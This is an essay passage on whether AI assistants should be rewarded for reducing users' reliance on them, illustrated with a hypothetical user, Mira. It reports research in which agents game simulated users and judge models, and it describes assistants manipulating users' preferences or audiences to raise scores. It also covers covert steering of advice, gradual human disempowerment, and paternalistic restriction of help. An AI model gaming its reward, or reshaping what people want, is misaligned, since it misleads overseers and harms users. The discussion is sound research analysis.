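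A simulated user can be as easy to exploit as a reward model. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained two versions of a customer-service agent with a language model playing the customer. The customer's wording was very predictable for one version and more varied for the other. The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner. But when a different language model played the customer, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its score did not decline with the customer it had trained with, so a developer who tested only with that simulator would have missed the problem. The agent trained with the varied customer held up better with the unfamiliar one.

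Blocking exploits one at a time can lead a model to find new ones. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model learned to get high scores from a small judge model by writing very long replies, asking needless clarifying questions and repeating what had just been said. The researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, and the model found others. All of the tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge, but the researchers couldn't afford to use it in training.

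These experiments used artificial customers and judges, and none of them rewarded independence. Still, given their results, a tutor or companion trained on simulated users would likely learn something about the simulator that doesn't help real users, such as how readily Yang and colleagues' simulated chess players follow hints.

### Changing the person who gives the score

Most of these tricks distort a measurement, but an assistant can also change the person being measured, which leaves the score accurate but worthless. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, who doesn't want to see them. Bob's ratings are sincere throughout. The system loses 100 points for the first theory, but seeing it turns Bob into a believer, and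 the system gains 100 points for each one after that, so it is ahead by the third.

Mira's assistant could do the same with her wish for company. In March she wants several friends she can ring. Finding them is slow, and it may be easier for the assistant to persuade her over many evenings that she is a solitary person who is happiest at home. By September she reports that she has all the company she wants.

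Judging the assistant by what Mira wanted in March is not a full remedy, because it would then keep pushing her toward nursing after she had found a better plan. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose preferences should count and find a fault in each.

| Preferences used to score the assistant | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Changing the person can pay off |
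| The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| The person's at the start | The assistant holds people to goals they have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the assistant | Helping someone reach better goals earns nothing |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | The assistant may be able to do almost nothing |
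| The person's right now, ignoring the future | Quick forms of influence still pay, and long-term help doesn't |
| One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All of them, so that every version of the person prefers having the assistant | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Several of the cautious options also prevent good influence. Some people want a tutor or a therapist to change how they think, and an assistant that could never affect what Mira wanted couldn't encourage her to hope for more than she did in March. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula can determine which influence is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without one.

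The problem is much smaller for skills. Mira's formula either matches the invoices or doesn't, whatever she has come to believe about it.

An assistant can also improve its score by changing who its users are. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news service that is scored on how well it predicts clicks. The service can raise its score by learning its readers' tastes or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. In the paper's simulation, readers' interests changed faster and further when the researchers ran many copies of the system and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. That selection could reward effects on the audience that the individual systems were never trained to pursue. A company that releases several versions of an assistant and keeps whichever scores best selects in a similar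 way, even if it trains each version only to score well on single replies.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to change users by moving each system to a different group of users at every step, so that it couldn't benefit later from the changes it caused. This worked in very simple tests but not in the news simulation. When other researchers reran the simulation in 2022, the swapping seemed to help at first, but readers' interests eventually drifted further than without it.

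Making systems short-sighted is another way to discourage them from changing their users, but Carroll and colleagues argue that it removes only the kinds of influence that take time to work. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses readers' trust later, so a short-sighted system would still be rewarded for using it. A reward for independence has to cover months anyway, which gives the assistant time to teach Mira and also time to talk her into things.

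### What each defence would stop

Keeping the test questions secret and setting them months later makes it harder to teach to the test. The delay also means that the effect of a flattering conversation will probably have faded. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used part of this defence when they checked their tutor for leaked solutions with a model that played no role in its reward. But a hidden test works only as long as the developer doesn't train on it, even indirectly, such as by training fifty versions and keeping the one with the best hidden score. Secrecy also doesn't address a depressed starting score or slow learners leaving before the test.

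A randomised comparison group deals with both problems, as long as the developer tests everyone who began. The developer can then compare only the final scores, and people who would have improved anyway will be about equally common in both groups. Where a starting score is unavoidable, as when paying for care, someone other than the provider can measure it. MedPAC's *Evaluating patient functional assessment* suggests having the hospital assess patients before it sends them on, and auditing providers whose figures look odd.

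Randomisation doesn't expose an assistant that teaches the test or inflates users' confidence, because both raise the scores of the group assigned to it. It also doesn't stop an assistant from concentrating on the people who are easiest to teach, as the British contractors did. Reporting results separately for the people who started with the lowest scores would reveal this.

To stop an assistant from becoming cold or useless, the developer could set a minimum for how helpful it must be while the user has it. For example, Mira's formulas might have to be right 85% of the time when she works with the assistant. But this would rule out some good teaching, such as that of the fading assistant in the earlier example, which let her get only 80% right while she was learning but left her much better off alone. The developer could exempt practice she has agreed to. A minimum also has to be specific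 enough to enforce. Work Programme contractors had to guarantee a minimum service, but Carter and Whitworth report that some guarantees were weak, inconsistent and possibly unenforceable.

Using several measures makes it harder to succeed by cheating on one, as long as a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. Suppose one assistant scores 0.9 for Mira's reported confidence, 0.9 for her satisfaction and 0.3 for what she can do alone, and another scores 0.65 on all three. The first wins if the reward is the average of the three scores, which is 0.7 for that assistant, but the second wins if the reward is the lowest score.

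The measures also need different weaknesses. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues penalised their tutor unless every judge accepted a conversation, but the judges were a single model given two sets of instructions and run twice on each. Whatever fooled that model under one set might well fool it under the other. A spreadsheet test, a count of the people Mira spoke to and her own account of her week have less in common. Persuading her to want less company could raise her satisfaction without raising the count.

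*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the reward for particular kinds of influence. In its example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, next to a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. The proposed method scores each plan as if the person were still on the short route, whatever the robot does, so pushing gains nothing and the robot takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the robot can still take the short route.

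For Mira, the protected quantity would be how much company she wants. Suppose she wants to see friends four times a month and sees them twice, which gives the assistant a score of 50%. If the assistant persuades her that twice is enough, an ordinary satisfaction score rises to 100%. A path-specific score still divides by the original four, so it stays at 50%. Helping her arrange one more evening a month raises it to 75%. Her skills have to stay unprotected, because teaching is meant to change them.

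This is the only one of the defences aimed directly at the assistant's incentive to change what people want, but it is hard to apply. The developer has to estimate what Mira would have wanted without the assistant's influence, and experiments alone can't reveal that over more than one step. An assistant with no incentive to change her may still do so by accident. In Farquhar and colleagues' version of the news simulation, their method slowed the drift in readers' interests, but even random recommendations caused some drift. They call a system stable if such accidental effects are unlikely to do harm, and know of no general way to prove that a system is stable. Loneliness seems a poor candidate for this kind of stability, since an hour of pleasant conversation every evening could easily alter how much Mira wants to go out, whatever the assistant is rewarded for.

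Finally, the developer could let Mira choose the goals, see how the assistant scores itself, and switch the whole thing off. She would probably notice if the assistant became cold or kept drilling her on formulas she never uses. These controls help only people who know about them, and many Work Programme claimants didn't know about their guarantees or how to complain. The controls are weakest against slow persuasion. If the assistant has convinced Mira that two evenings a month are plenty, she will lower the goal herself. The developer could ask her to confirm a change like that after a week without the assistant, ideally after she has talked it over with a friend.

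## When should an assistant leave a person's reliance alone?

A reward for independence is worth protecting from gaming only if people would be better off needing their assistants less, and many wouldn't be. A general duty to reduce people's need for assistants depends on three claims: relying on an assistant leaves people less able to manage without it, this is bad for them, and the assistant should do something about it even if they haven't asked. The withdrawal experiments support the first claim for some skills, but the other two are easier to dispute.

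### Harmless reliance and the cost of learning

People would be much worse off without doctors to read their scans or maps to get around a strange city, but nobody thinks the doctor has harmed them by being needed. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, want developers to treat lost skills as a safety risk, but they accept that calculators do little or no harm to adults who already know arithmetic. They also mention the philosophers Clark and Chalmers, who hold that a tool someone can reliably use may count as part of that person's mind. If so, testing Mira without her assistant is a bit like testing her eyesight without her glasses. The comparison is generous to assistants, though, because a company can change an assistant overnight.

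Learning a skill also takes time from something else. Suppose Mira would need ten hours to learn lookup formulas properly. She uses 100 of them a year, and whenever the assistant is unavailable she loses half an hour finding someone to help. If that happens with 2 of the 100, the skill would save her an hour a year, and she would need ten years to recover the time she spent learning it. If it happens with 20, perhaps because one client bans AI tools, she would recover that time in a year.

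This calculation leaves out the assistant's mistakes. If five of its formulas are wrong and only someone who understands formulas would notice, that understanding could be worth far more than an hour a year. As assistants become more accurate and more widely available, both reasons for learning get weaker, and Mira may do better to spend the ten hours on her nursing application.

The third claim raises the problem of paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own good. Chalkidis and Søgaard want assistants to prompt more reflection. In their example, DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, normally responds to a request for a recipe with a long answer, but with their instructions it asks questions that make the user think about what they want. Some cooks would enjoy this, but a parent with hungry children might not. Anthropic tells Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can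 work out what is good for them, and counts needless unhelpfulness as a real harm.

### Independence as control

Disabled people have thought about needing help for much longer than AI developers have. Ratzka's *Independent Living and Our Organizations* (1997) explains that the independent living movement demands that disabled people have the same choices and control over everyday life as other people, not that they do everything by themselves. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 5* (2017) similarly defines independence as the freedom to choose and control, not just the ability to carry out daily activities alone.

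Ratzka's definition of independence conflicts with measuring independence by taking the assistant away. A blind woman who has an assistant read her letters to her would appear dependent if tested this way. By Ratzka's definition, she may be more independent than before, because she no longer has to show her bank statements to a neighbour.

Doing everything unaided can reduce a person's control over their life. *An Autonomy-Perspective on the Design of Assistive Technology Experiences* (2019), based on fieldwork with 15 people with multiple sclerosis, describes how some of them sought autonomy by managing their daily energy. Someone who spends the morning getting dressed without help may have no energy left for work or friends.

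The Committee also says that a disabled person should control who helps them, and how, when and where. It counts rigid routines and paternalism among the marks of an institution, and says that even an individual home can have them. The Committee was writing about housing and human helpers, but an assistant that rationed its help on a schedule the user hadn't chosen would have something in common with those institutions.

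Control is a demanding standard for AI companies too. Replika's users, for example, had no say when their companions changed. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models covertly steer advice toward their own opinions, and users can't control steering they don't know about. So the disability movement's definition gives developers good reason to stop pushing people to do without help, but under that definition an assistant isn't acceptable just because people find it convenient.

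### Losses people don't see

One reason to intervene is that people don't always notice what they lose. *Depending on Independence*, a disabled researcher's account of daily life with assistive technology, describes a mechanism for moving between wheelchair and bed that eroded a physical skill the researcher had worked hard to gain. It also describes smart thermostats whose failure in winter created a potentially dangerous situation. Someone can value a device, choose it freely and still lose something they would have wanted to keep. Similarly, the Turkish students didn't realise that GPT Base had hurt their learning.

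If people don't know what they are giving up, their agreement means less. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues set out three widely accepted conditions for valid consent: the person must be capable of consenting, choose without coercion, and know the relevant facts. Emotional dependence threatens free choice when someone finds it very hard to part with an assistant. Knowing the relevant facts is difficult for everyone, because nobody yet knows what five years of nightly conversation with an assistant does to a person. Manzini and colleagues add that accepting the terms of service on the first day isn't enough for valid consent, because users can't foresee what they will later use the assistant for.

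Staying with a companion is especially poor evidence of consent when the companion has pressed the user to stay, as the companions described in Chen and Hiniker's interviews did. Some of them also insisted on sexual intimacy that the user didn't want. In a human relationship, friends wouldn't take someone's staying as proof that all was well.

A person may still be able to choose to rely on an assistant when the evidence of their consent is weak. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds no clear evidence that using chatbots causes any particular mental health problem. It also reproduces a survey in which regular users of AI companions most often said they used them for enjoyment and curiosity. De Freitas describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming,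 yet few people would want a company to override an adult's decision to play them.

### Could a society rely on AI too much?

Choices that are sensible for each person can still harm society. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that such choices could lead to "gradual disempowerment", a permanent loss of human influence without a sudden takeover by AI. Governments and economies now have to take some account of people because they depend on people's work. If AI systems do that work better and more cheaply, firms will replace their staff, officials will rely on AI to draft and carry out laws, and AI systems will produce much of what people read and watch. Competition puts any firm or country that holds back at a disadvantage. A state that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to serve them, and they have less power to make it do so. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social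 singularity?*, describes the result as an effectively irreversible drift in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests.

Sharma and colleagues suggest how everyday reliance might contribute. Before AI systems compete with people directly, people who work with assistants will probably compete with people who don't. If those who use assistants win because they are faster, but let the assistants make value judgements they don't really share, much important work could stop reflecting human values while people are still nominally doing it.

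*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that they would still own capital, could tax AI systems' earnings, and would shape culture through what they buy and watch. The leaders of states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. The notes therefore conclude that, unless the AI systems are misaligned (roughly, they pursue aims people don't want), the more likely danger is power becoming concentrated in a few people's hands. If the systems are well aligned, it might be a mistake not to hand decisions over to them. The notes add that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

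Much of this disagreement depends on what "aligned" means. According to *Also very rough response*, a comment defending the original argument, the danger remains if alignment means only that an AI system does roughly what its developer wants and approves. It disappears only under a far more ambitious definition, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Jedlička also objects that the scenario includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, such as organised opposition. This criticism is fair, but people can resist a bad decision only if enough of them can still recognise that it is bad.

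None of this gives an assistant a reason to withhold a spreadsheet formula from Mira. For humans to keep their influence, some people must be able to audit AI systems, run a hospital or power grid when those systems fail, and judge whether a law serves them, but office workers don't need to remember lookups. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence, so those are the abilities to protect. Employers and governments could pay people to keep practising them. An assistant that made Mira practise lookups for the sake of civilisation would spend her time on a goal she hadn't chosen and achieve very little.

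### Would the person endorse it?

Anthropic takes a middle position, in which Claude can go along with reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Claude should respond differently if the person has said they want to improve, or if it can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of it.

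Manzini and colleagues describe ideal preferences as those a person would have if fully informed and able to think clearly and rationally about them. Nobody can observe these preferences, so the test is hard to apply. Mira may never have thought about her evening conversations, and if she thinks about them with the assistant's help, the assistant may influence her conclusion. She might also reflect carefully and endorse a life with hardly any friends. Someone who believes friendship is good for people whether or not they want it will find the test too permissive, but a developer who acted on that belief would be imposing one idea of a good life on millions of people. Sharma and colleagues warn that an assistant that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering them, even if it means well.

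Developers already make some of these decisions when they train a model. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines whether people who build rules into an AI system coerce users who don't accept those rules. If they do, the system is only their means. Whether a rule coerces someone depends on the circumstances. It hardly coerces Mira if she can switch to another app, but it might if her employer allows only the assistant that has the rule.

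An assistant can get some way by considering where it is and what the user has said. Let p be the chance that a person asking for a formula wants to learn how to write one. Suppose that just giving the formula to someone who wanted to learn costs them 5 points, and that teaching someone who only wanted the formula costs them 1. The expected costs are:

- giving the formula: 5p
- teaching: 1 − p

In an accounts office where p is 0.1, the expected loss is 0.5 from giving the formula and 0.9 from teaching it, so the assistant should give it. On a course website where p is 0.6, the expected losses are 3 and 0.4, so it should teach. If asking "Do you want the formula, or to learn how it works?" causes a loss of 0.2 through annoyance, asking is better than guessing in both places. But asking before each of ten formulas would bring that loss to 2, so the assistant should ask once and remember the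 answer.

These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that people answer honestly and know what they want. That assumption is reasonable for questions about formulas, but much less so for a question such as "Are you relying on me too much?" A user who is attached to the assistant may find that hard to answer, and the company may prefer a particular answer.

### Four people who rely on an assistant

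A professional programmer who asks an assistant for routine code should normally get the code. She has probably written hundreds of similar functions and can decide how to use her time. The main exception is when she needs to maintain her ability to check the assistant's work, since the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study fell furthest behind on debugging. If she is responsible for software that runs a hospital's drug pumps, her employer can reasonably require her to stay in practice, because her mistakes would harm other people.

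Students are different because the answer to an exercise usually has little use apart from helping them learn. An adult who enrolls on a course has already expressed a wish to learn, which is better evidence of what they would endorse than a late-night request for the answer. An assistant provided for the course should therefore start with hints, but it can do tasks the course isn't meant to teach, such as formatting a biology student's bibliography. For children, parents and teachers should make more of these decisions.

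Reducing need is the wrong goal for a blind user who has images described, because gradually withdrawing help will not teach him to see them. He needs accurate descriptions, control over what the assistant describes, and a backup. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) finds that the image-description app Be My AI helps visually impaired people gather information independently, but that because of its errors, they still fall back on their own judgement or sighted help. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind people used AI tools to turn the visual instructions in product manuals into steps they could follow, but the tools sometimes invented details or responded as if the user could see.

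Even here, some skills are worth keeping if the user wants them. Be My AI works from still images, so it can't safely replace a blind traveller's navigation training. A developer also shouldn't assume that he wants to do without people. He might like a guidance device on a work trip but prefer to have his sister guide him on holiday. Branham, who studies assistive technology, points out that a device guiding a blind person through an airport displaces a sighted guide, and that disabled people often value working together for its own sake. With Bennett and Brady, she has proposed designing for interdependence as well as independence.

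The isolated man who talks to a companion every night is the hardest case. He may have tried everything else. His own judgment carries some weight, but less than the programmer's, because he may be attached to the companion and have nothing to compare it with. His need may also be growing without his noticing. A reasonable approach is to keep talking to him, help him find human company if he is willing, and review with him every few months whether the conversations still do him good. Ending them abruptly could be cruel. Princeton CITP's *Emotional Reliance on AI* quotes a user who wrote "I lost my only friend overnight" when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o.

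### Asking, defaults, advice and time limits

Asking the user interferes least, and it is nearly always enough for the programmer and the blind man. It works less well when people haven't thought about the question. A default they can change helps then, because it gives them something sensible without requiring a decision. For example, a tutor could begin with hints, as long as the student can find the setting to change this. But many people never change a default, so a developer who sets one is still choosing for them and should be able to explain why most would approve. Some defaults can also be harder to change than others. A school might let a student switch to full answers only after attempting the problem.

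Advice to stop leaves the decision with the user but can hurt. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper arguing that compulsory reminders that a chatbot isn't human may do little for people who knowingly sought one out, and may deepen the distress of those who are already isolated. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) identifies a related problem for designers, who may spoil the intimacy users value if they stress that the relationship is one-sided, but may deepen users' dependence if they hide it. The isolated man might take "You could ring your brother before we talk tonight" quite well, but he would learn nothing from "You have been chatting for two hours."

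Enforced time limits need the strongest justification, because they override what a person wants at that moment. Time spent is a poor measure of whether reliance is harmful. A cap of one hour a day would cut off a blind man who needs the assistant for longer than that to read his post, but it would let a lonely man talk to it for an hour every night for years. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) notes that overly restrictive responses lead people to disengage or find ways around them. Someone shut out of one companion app may move to a worse one. A limit could also cut someone off in the middle of a crisis.

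The case for limits is stronger for children, who can't consent to the same things as adults. Manzini and colleagues distinguish between pop-up notices that warn adults after long use and firmer limits that parents can set. Adults can also set limits for themselves. If Mira decides one morning that the app should close at ten that night and stay closed until breakfast, enforcing the limit respects her considered choice, even if she objects when it closes. The app should still give her a way to reach a person if she needs one, and let her drop the rule the next day.
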